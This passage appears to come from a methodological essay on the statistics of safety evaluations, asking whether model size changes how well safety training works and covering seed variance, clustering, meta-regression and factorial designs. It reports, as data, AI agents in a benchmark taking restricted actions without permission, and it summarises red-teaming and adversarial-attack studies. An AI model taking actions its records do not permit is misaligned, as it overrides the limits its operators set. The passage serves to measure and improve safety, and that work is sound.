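Results also vary between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation across 150 checkpoints in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion on each of two general-purpose datasets, which each contained 14,624 harmless questions and answers. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which change random aspects of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints. The other 50 came from Llama models trained on Llama's own answers to the same questions. For each checkpoint, they measured the share of 440 SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled.

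Fraser and colleagues first tested the same model five times. The scores varied enough between runs to change a researcher's interpretation, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. The researchers then compared seeds and found that fine-tuning on the two original datasets always made the models considerably more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

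With 440 fixed prompts, variation in the sampled answers alone would give a standard error of at most two points at that level. The nine-point range across five runs therefore probably includes real differences between the trained models, although it is the largest of many ranges. A developer normally trains each release once. If safety training varies as much as this fine-tuning did, two releases with the same size and recipe could differ by almost as much as the DID in the invented example. The study covered small models and training that weakened safety, so the figure may not hold for large releases.

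The top layer is everything else that differs between releases, including the data recipe. In the invented data, prompts account for only about 4 of the 100 squared points of variance between releases of the same size. Unlimited prompts would lower the standard error from 7.1 to 6.9, whereas four more releases of each size would lower it to 5.0.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same kind of limit in 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Scores depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Most of the benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds. Adding even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1.

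### Pairing the same prompts

The calculation of the 1.4 treated the before and after answers as unrelated, but some prompts are harder to refuse than others in both tests. A paired analysis takes the difference on each prompt first. The variance of a difference is

Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 Cov(before, after).

Suppose S1 fulfilled 36% of the prompts both times. The covariance is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. The variance per prompt therefore falls from 0.48 to 0.24, so the standard error of S1's change falls from 2.2 to 1.5 points.

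To pair the whole comparison, the developer calculates each prompt's average change in the large releases, subtracts its average change in the small ones, and finds the standard error of these 1,000 differences. Pairing can make much smaller differences detectable. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged answers.

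Pairing requires the same prompts in both tests, so it cannot be used when an attacker writes new attacks for each model. It also does not reduce the variation between releases, so a paired interval for the DID still applies only to these eight releases.

### Clustering by release or family

Clustered standard errors allow observations in the same group to be correlated. They matter for prompts too, since test sets often contain paraphrases or translations of one request. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Questions about the role of model size require clustering by release.

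The usual formula adds up the errors within each cluster, squares the totals and sums them. It relies on having many clusters. With eight releases, it divides the 300 squared points in each group by 4² instead of 3 × 4, which gives a standard error of √(300/16 + 300/16) = 6.1 points. With the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, the interval is −22 to +2, much narrower than the correct −27 to +7.

Releases from the same family may not be independent either. Suppose the developer launched S1 with L1, S2 with L2 and so on, and each pair shares improvements in safety training. The family is then the cluster, and it is natural to subtract the small release's change from the large release's change within each family. The four differences are 0, −20, −20 and 0. Their average is still −10 and the standard error is 5.8, but with only three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval runs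 from −28 to +8.

| What counts as independent | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1.4 | −12.8 to −7.2 |
| Releases, large-sample clustered formula | 6.1 | −22.0 to +2.0 |
| Releases, t-interval | 7.1 | −27.3 to +7.3 |
| Families, t-interval | 5.8 | −28.4 to +8.4 |

Bootstrapping does not avoid the problem. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only individual runs dramatically understates uncertainty. A cluster bootstrap draws whole releases and keeps all their answers, while a hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the answers within each release. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical version as more conservative, but both versions have only eight releases to draw from. Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap,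 but according to *Randomization Inference* (2024) it appears to need rather restrictive conditions on how similar the clusters are.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model puts the layers into one equation. For prompt i, release j and test t, it might be

log-odds of a harmful answer = a_j + p_i + (b0 + bG G_j + v_j) Post_t.

Here a_j is the release's starting level, p_i is the prompt's difficulty, and bG is the difference that size makes to the change. The term v_j lets releases of the same size respond differently to the intervention. An analyst who omits v_j again treats prompts as replicates, even if the rest of the model is sophisticated.

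Such models can use incomplete data and separate the sources of variation. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, summarises a 2026 publication that applied them to 22 language models. The statistical models often gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared a Bayesian version with the cluster bootstrap on a test of agents. The Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

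Stable estimates can still be wrong. Eight releases contain little information about how much v_j varies. If the changes are normally distributed, the invented standard deviation of 10 points between releases of the same size has a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 points. A Bayesian model supplements this limited information with a prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible beforehand, so the developer should report how the answer changes under other priors. A prior cannot replace a missing comparison group, such as large releases with the old recipe.

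### Random-effects meta-regression

Meta-regression, which medical researchers use to compare trials, needs only one line of data per release. The developer first calculates each release's change, ΔY_j, and its sampling variance, s_j², from the prompts, using pairing and clustering where appropriate. The model is

ΔY_j = b0 + bG G_j + u_j + e_j,

where e_j is sampling error with variance s_j² and u_j is the remaining difference between releases, with variance τ². The developer estimates τ² from the spread that sampling error cannot explain, and then fits a regression in which each release has a weight of 1/(τ² + s_j²). Finally, a small-sample correction such as Knapp and Hartung's rescales the standard error to match the observed scatter, and uses the t-distribution instead of 1.96.

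For the invented data, s_j² is between 3.2 and 4.8 and τ² is about 96, so the weights are almost equal. The result is again −10, with an interval of −27 to +7. The method is more useful when releases were tested on different numbers of prompts. If S1 had been tested on only 100 prompts, its weight would be about 30% lower.

The main weakness is the estimate of τ², which can be zero by chance when there are few releases. Setting τ² to zero in the invented data gives a DID of −10.4 and, before any correction, a standard error of 1.4. Releases that score near 0% then also get more weight, only because p(1 − p)/n is smallest there.

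### Intervals in three evaluations from 2026

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests with a link and recorded how often they fetched the page. Translating the requests into Igbo raised this rate by 27.5 points on average, with rises in individual models ranging from 2.2 to 56.1 points. Treating the ten models as a sample from a wider population gives an interval of about 16 to 39 points for the average rise. The published 95% interval of 20.2 to 26.3, around a rise of 23.3 points, uses only the most strictly checked translations and is far too narrow to predict the effect in another model.

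Their results also allow a rough comparison by size. The table gives the average rise for four languages with little text on the web (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole) in the six models with published parameters.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 | 10.8 |
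| Gemma 4 | 31 | 2.8 |

The two largest models rose by 23.5 points less on average than the other four. A t-interval for this difference is −38 to −9, but it assumes normal distributions, which cannot be checked with only six models. In a permutation test, none of the other 14 ways to pick two models gives such a large difference, so p is 1/15, or 0.067, the lowest value the test can give with these group sizes. The two largest models also belong to newer generations, and Nawal and colleagues use size only to label the groups, not to explain the difference.

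*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) estimated how the effect of an agent's software depends on the model's capability, also with six models, and included a jackknife, which repeats the analysis with each model left out in turn. For the invented data, the DID would be −8.3 if any one of S1 to S3 or L2 to L4 were left out, and −15 if either S4 or L1 were left out.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs of situations that differ in one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload, and measured how much that fact changed each of six models' decisions. They bootstrapped over pairs, keeping repeated answers together, and checked the results by resampling the 43 template families behind the pairs. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint made all six models more sensitive to the fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 points, but the interaction between this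 framing and the range of available actions differed between models in both direction and size. The intervals describe each model's behaviour on similar pairs, and six models provide little evidence about which property of a model explains the differences.

### Why interactions need more data

The eight releases allow a much more precise estimate of the average effect than of how the effect differs by size. If releases of the same size vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change of −30 has a standard error of 10/√8 = 3.5. The DID compares two halves of the data, so its standard error is 10 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 7.1, twice as large. Estimating the DID as precisely as the average change would take four times as many releases. The DID is also only a third as large as the average change, so the developer would need 4 × 3² = 36 times as many releases to make it as large relative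 to its standard error.

A less ambitious target is an 80% chance of detecting a true DID of 10 points at the 5% level, which requires about 17 releases of each size. A true DID of 5 points requires about 64 of each. With four of each, the chance of detecting a 10-point DID is about 22%, and a significant estimate would tend to exaggerate the true difference. The standard error is then 7.1 points, so an estimate must exceed 17.3 points to be significant, which is at least 70% above a true difference of 10.

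A nonsignificant result also does not show that size is irrelevant. If the DID had been exactly zero with the same standard error, the interval would have been −17 to +17, so size could still add 15 points to the improvement or take 15 away. To argue that size makes no important difference, the developer has to choose in advance the largest difference it would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such equivalence bounds before testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. With bounds of ±5 points and the conventional 90% interval, the developer would need about 23 releases of each size even if the estimate were exactly zero.

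### Testing many properties

Besides size, a developer could test many other properties, such as the release date, the length of text a model can read, the number of languages and whether it accepts images. If none of 20 properties matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

With eight releases, a false modifier can look especially convincing. They can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so a long list of properties will probably contain some that divide them identically. Any property that happened to match the data recipe would perfectly separate the −20s from the −40s, with the lowest possible p-value of 0.029, even if it had nothing to do with safety training.

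Nawal and colleagues use the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. If a developer has four releases on each side and tests just two properties, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The developer therefore has to name one property to test before looking at the changes, report the rest as ideas to test on later releases, and state how many properties it tried.

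### What the releases represent

All these intervals for size assume, as Xu and colleagues do, that the units come from a common population. But a developer's eight releases may be all the models it has launched. If it only wants to describe those eight, they are not a sample from a larger population, and the uncertainty comes from the prompts, answers and grading.

Messing treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and do not want to generalise to other models. Hardy and colleagues instead treat them as draws from the population of frontier models represented in their data. A developer that wants to know how size will affect its next release is closer to Hardy and colleagues' position, but its releases are not random draws. Each builds on the last, so eight releases may contain less independent information than the formulas assume, and the next may use a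 method that none of the eight used.

The data also include only models that passed the developer's release criteria. Suppose the developer holds back any large model that still fulfils more than 30% of harmful requests after safety training, but accepts up to 45% from a small one. L1, at 30%, would only just qualify. A large model that responded slightly less well to the training would be missing from the data, while S2, at 42%, is included. The large releases would then show a bigger average improvement even if size had no effect on how well the training worked, and standard errors calculated from the released models would not account for this bias.

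## Studies that vary model size by design

A developer that studies only its released models has to guess what else changed along with size. It can learn more by choosing models that differ in fewer ways, or by training models for the comparison. The table lists four designs for identifying causal interaction, from least to most direct.

| Design | What researchers no longer have to assume | What may still vary with size |
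|---|---|---|
| Models from many developers | Nothing | Developer, release date, data recipe, safety training |
| Several sizes from one model family | That developers of large models otherwise resemble developers of small ones | Training method, amount of text, settings chosen for each size |
| A size ladder trained with one recipe | Factorial parallel trends | Settings, compute, effects of other tuning between the tests |
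| Every size trained with and without the intervention, over several seeds | Parallel trends and no anticipation | Anything the researchers chose to change together with the parameters |

A model family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes. In a size ladder, researchers train models of several sizes, or use models that someone else trained for this purpose, and keep the rest of the procedure as constant as they can. The models then differ only in size and by chance, so the small ones would have responded to the intervention like the large ones if the researchers had made them large. But general tuning between the before and after tests could still change large models more than small ones, and researchers could detect this only by also testing copies that did not receive the intervention.

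### Slopes within and across families

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine trials, because patients differ within each trial and the trials differ from one another. In *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*, Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with the question of whether a scheme that sends stroke patients home early and supports them there shortens the hospital stay more for patients who have a carer.

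Within trials, the scheme shortened the stay by 6.64 days more for patients with a carer than for those without (p = 0.077). But across trials, it shortened the stay less where more patients had carers (p < 0.001). When each group was pooled across trials, the reduction was 2.23 days smaller for patients with carers. Fisher and colleagues call the within-trial analysis "deft", the across-trial analysis "daft" and the pooled analysis "deluded".

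For language models, families take the place of trials. Let M be the average log size of the models in a release's family. The regression

ΔY = b0 + bW (G − M) + bA M + u + error

estimates one slope within families, bW, and another across them, bA. The term u is each family's remaining deviation from the line. A regression on G alone forces the two slopes to be equal. Its OLS coefficient is an average of them, weighted by how much of the variation in size lies within families and how much lies between them.

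This explains the six points per tenfold increase in size that the earlier regression found in the invented data. Treat the old and new recipes as two families. Their average log sizes are 0.75 and 2.25, and their average changes are −20 and −40 points, so the slope across families is −20 / 1.5 = −13.3. Within each family, the slope is zero. Of the variation in size, 55% lies within families and 45% between them:

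0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × (−13.3) = −6.

If each family had covered a wider range of sizes, the pooled slope would have been closer to zero, even with the same intervention and recipes. Giving each family a random intercept does not solve the problem unless the regression also includes M.

When the slopes are separated, a family with only one size contributes nothing to the within-family estimate, just as one large trial in Montreal, where every patient had a carer, contributed nothing to the within-trial estimate. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled analysis can have more statistical power. When they reanalysed 31 published interactions, the pooled result was significant in 16% of cases and the within-trial result in 6%. They still recommend the within-trial analysis because pooling risks bias. Only two of the 82 meta-analyses they reviewed clearly used the within-trial analysis.

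Comparing language models across families can give a different result from comparing sizes within one family. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about life and values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They defined a "safety tax" as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on harmless ones. Among 17 safety-trained models of known size, the correlation between size and the tax was 0.169 (p = 0.517), and they concluded that the training recipe matters more than the number of parameters. But within the Olmo 3 family, the tax was 25.3 points for the final 32-billion-parameter model and 9.8 for the final 7-billion-parameter model.

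The correlation is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because with 17 models its 95% interval is roughly −0.34 to 0.60. The Olmo 3 comparison suggests effect modification, because the tax in that family rose with each stage of training after SFT, but two models are too few to establish causal interaction. The pattern was different in Gemma 3, where refusal of sensitive questions was lowest in the middle-sized model (0.7% at 12 billion parameters) and highest in the largest (5.2% at 27 billion).

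*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also reports no consistent relationship between size and safety, and finds that larger models tend to be more vulnerable to attack within most open model families. These results describe finished models and include no scores from before the safety intervention, so they are not evidence of effect modification or causal interaction.

Models in the same family may differ in more than size. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's answers. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models. It found that distillation without further training on the small model's own answers could cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. If a developer distils only its smallest models, the slope across sizes within the family will include the effect of distillation.

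### What changes along with size in a ladder

Anthropic ran an early experiment with several sizes and several safety interventions, on models that are now mainly of historical interest. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, crossed three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) with four model types:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
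- a model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour in its prompt;
- a model that generated 16 answers and kept those that a preference model, trained on human judgements, scored as least harmful;
- a model trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high scores from the preference model.

The researchers randomly assigned 324 crowdworkers to the models and collected 38,961 attempts to make them behave badly. By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend. The plain models provide the untreated scores, so the comparison doesn't need to assume parallel trends. The result supports a causal interaction, but not one between RLHF and parameter count alone, because the researchers also matched each preference model's size to that of the model it trained. They point out that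 training a small model with a large preference model would have separated the effects of the two sizes.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. The RLHF models had learned to get high scores from the same kind of scorer later used to evaluate them. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared model sizes more cleanly by using Pythia, a family whose models were all trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They turned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by adding a string of tokens to the input designed to cause a mistake. The safety intervention was adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the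 model again and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples.

Before adversarial training, larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not others. When the models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they classified spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate.

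A large model could need fewer rounds because it starts out more robust, even if size does not make the training more effective. Suppose that each round halves the odds of a successful attack at every size. A small model with an initial attack success rate of 80% needs four rounds to reach 20%, while a large one that starts at 50% needs two. After two rounds, both rates have fallen by 30 percentage points, so there is no interaction in percentage points or in log-odds. Howe and colleagues similarly report that large models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training did not increase it. For the attack used in training, their results therefore give little support for a causal interaction.

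Other attacks produced different results. When the attack string appeared slightly earlier in the prompt than it had during training, large models kept most of their new robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. This supports a causal interaction in which larger models benefit more from the training. But when Howe and colleagues trained the models on weak attacks made of random tokens and tested them on the stronger attack, small models benefited more. The stronger attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%.

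The comparison also depends on whether researchers give each model size the same number of rounds or the same amount of compute. If the large model in the example has ten times as many parameters, each of its rounds takes about ten times as much compute, so its two rounds use about five times as much as the small model's four. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to become equally robust.

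Differences in training settings between model sizes can be harder to notice. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used three passes through the safety fine-tuning data for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and four for the one with 7 billion. If the fourth pass lowered harmful compliance by three points, those points would be included in the apparent effect of size. Identical settings aren't always fairer, because a learning rate that works well for a small model may work badly for a large one. Researchers can instead give every size the same number of trials for tuning its settings, and define the intervention as the whole procedure, including that tuning.

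Two experiments from 2026 applied safety training to several sizes of Qwen 3. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) used reinforcement learning on five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and lowered the average safety error by 15.56 to 30.42 percentage points, depending on the model. This clear difference between models is evidence of effect modification on the percentage-point scale. It would support causal interaction only if the five starting models differed only in size and if other effects of the training, such as better reasoning, changed their safety scores by the same amount, if at all.

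*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training examples in stages, at three model sizes. The advantage of the staged version grew with size. Both versions can start from the same model at each size, so this comparison removes differences in starting level and supports effect modification by size. However, it does not measure the benefit of safety training over none. The advantage of staging was also smaller with a larger and noisier set of examples.

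Model size can also affect grading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a grader that looks for harmful content with one that checks whether the model complied. The two agreed better on larger models, perhaps because small models give less coherent answers. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, harmfulness scores often fell during fine-tuning while compliance scores rose.

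The choice of test requests can cause a similar problem. In an additional test on Qwen 2.5 chat models, Howe and colleagues found that larger models resisted attacks better, and they attributed this to safety training. But they counted only the requests that a model had refused before the attack, about 56% for the smallest model and 98% for the largest, so the models were scored on different sets of requests. The test also lacks scores from before the safety training, so its result supports neither reading of the training's effect.

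### Training each size with and without the intervention

A factorial experiment varies both the safety intervention and model size, which provides the data for the missing column of the potential-outcomes table. Because the researchers control both factors, they don't have to adjust for confounders as Bansak's method does. They still need several seeds for each combination, since a single training run could be unusually good or bad.

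*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers one part of this design, comparing models of a single size with and without a safety intervention. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of general text. The intervention inserted short safety verdicts into that text after every hundred words or so and used the same format during SFT, while the control models were trained without verdicts. The models trained with verdicts resisted every type of attack better, including further fine-tuning meant to weaken their safety training.

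Without results at other sizes, this result cannot show whether the verdicts make more difference in large models, so it is not evidence of effect modification or causal interaction by size. It also measures only what the verdicts add beyond the safety examples already in the control models' SFT data.

Li and colleagues also show that the data recipe can matter a lot when model size stays fixed. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens. An attack that started the model's answer for it succeeded 43.0% of the time when they had rewritten harmful text as warnings, and 30.6% when they had removed it. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. A developer that changed both its recipe and its model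 size could easily mistake differences this large for an effect of size.

### Factors that an evaluator can assign

Some possible modifiers are much easier to study than model size. An evaluator can give the same model a request in English and then in Japanese, but cannot change the model's size between the two tests.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, used this advantage in simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents. He varied both the language and the share of agents that had instructions to behave safely, and measured harmful group behaviour with a composite index. In English, more agents with safety instructions meant less harmful behaviour, with a standardised effect of −1.844. In Japanese, it meant more, with an effect of +0.771 (p = 0.038). Because the experimenter chose both the language and the instructions, this is evidence of a causal interaction between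 them. (Language here includes everything that changed with the translation.)

A second experiment covered 16 languages, and the effect of the instructions again depended on the language. Fukui then compared the effects with the Power Distance Index, a measure of how far a society accepts unequal power, and the correlation was 0.474 (p = 0.064). Fukui could assign a language but not the index score of the society where people speak it, and languages from high-scoring societies may also differ in grammar or in how much training text exists. The correlation could therefore at most show effect modification by the index, even though the interaction with language is causal.

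The reversal in Japanese also depended on the model. In a smaller experiment with three models, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese did not appear in all of them. An experimenter who assigns the language can measure its effect in the models tested, but needs more models to find out whether the result is general.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides a similar contrast between assigned and observed factors. It gives AI agents office tasks, such as approving a payment, and checks whether they take actions that company records do not permit. The tasks differ in how hard the deciding evidence is to find. Average safety was 97.8% when the evidence was in plain view, 88.1% when the agent had to look it up and 81.5% when it had to combine several records or apply specialist knowledge.

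But the harder tasks also differed in content and in the number of turns. Zhao and Lin therefore built 29 new items that independently varied how hard the evidence was to find and whether the request reminded the agent to check. They did not detect lower scores when the evidence was harder to find, and the interaction between difficulty and the reminder was −2.0 points (interval −4.9 to +0.9). The original pattern could still hold elsewhere, because the new items covered fewer situations and four of the six models had nearly perfect scores.

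In another experiment, the request stayed the same and only the records changed. Agents took a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that they lacked permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. The difference of 6.8 points (interval 1.9 to 13.0) comes from 27 matched tasks, so it is an effect of the missing evidence in those tasks. The effect varied widely between tasks. In one task, which required a running total of data sent abroad, the rate rose from 11.1% to 72.2%. Without that task and three other privacy tasks, the overall difference was 1.8 points and its interval included zero.

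The researchers assigned whether the record was missing but not the kind of task, and they picked out the four privacy tasks after seeing the results. The difference in effect between those tasks and the others is therefore effect modification by task. To find out whether the need for a running total causes the difference, they would have to write versions of the same task with and without that need.

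### A feasible experiment

A developer could test the claim about size with models much smaller than its releases. For example, it could train models with 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 billion parameters on each of two data recipes, with five seeds per combination, for a total of 40 general training runs. With 20 billion tokens per run, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which would take roughly 3,700 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. The models with 3 billion parameters account for two thirds of this.

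The developer then makes two copies of each model. One goes through a training stage with safety examples, and the other goes through the same stage with an equal number of harmless examples in their place. Both copies come from the same general training run, so they share its random variation. For each pair, let

D = (score with safety examples) − (score without them).

The causal interaction is the slope of D against log size in a regression that includes the recipe. This estimate does not require the before score, but measuring it would show how well the before-and-after method works when the answer is known.

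The number of seeds a study needs depends on how much the results vary between training runs. *DACE* (2026) repeated two safety-training methods with three seeds each on a model with 7 billion parameters. On one set of adversarial requests, the standard deviations were 0.70 and 1.55 percentage points. Estimates from three seeds are imprecise, and the 95% interval around 1.55 runs from 0.8 to almost 10. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point range across five fine-tuning runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, a more cautious figure for planning.

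If each copy's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, D has a standard deviation of 5.7. With 40 pairs, the standard error of the slope is then 1.6 points per tenfold increase in size, and the 95% interval extends 3.2 points either side of the estimate, which is enough to distinguish the −6 in the invented releases from zero. With one seed per combination instead of five, the interval would extend 9.3 points either side, which is too wide to make that distinction.

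The test needs requests that some models at every size still fulfil. Li and colleagues found attack success rates near zero for direct harmful requests, even in their control models, and needed stronger attacks to see a difference. The developer should use one fixed set of attacks on all the models, and could add attacks adapted to each model. The test should also include harmless requests, in case safety training makes models of some sizes refuse everything. People should check a sample of the grades at every size, because the smallest models may produce text that is hard to grade.

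Before looking at the results, the developer should write down what each one would mean:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The slope is about −6 with both recipes | Greater size makes the safety training more effective |
| The slope is near zero with both recipes, but D is larger with the new recipe | The pattern in the releases is effect modification, with size standing in for the recipe |
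| The slope is about −6 with the new recipe and zero with the old one | Size and recipe work together, so the causal interaction depends on the mix of recipes |
| The slope is clear in percentage points but absent in log-odds | The result depends on the effect measure |
| Scores without safety examples change more in large models | Trends are not parallel, and the DID in the releases may be biased |

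This ladder keeps the amount of text the same at every size. A developer that trains its larger models on more text could add a second ladder in which text grows in step with the parameters, from 2 billion tokens for the smallest models to 60 billion for the largest. With one recipe and three seeds, this would take about 2,300 more chip-hours. If the slope appeared only in the second ladder, the larger benefit would require the extra text as well as more parameters.

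None of these models is as large as a commercial release, and a slope between 0.1 and 3 billion parameters may not continue to 1,000 billion. The developer can check this by making the same two copies of its next large model before safety training. It can keep the copy without safety examples inside the company, so the public would not be exposed to an unprotected model. Making that copy would cost far less than another general training run, and testing it would provide the untreated score that the released models cannot.
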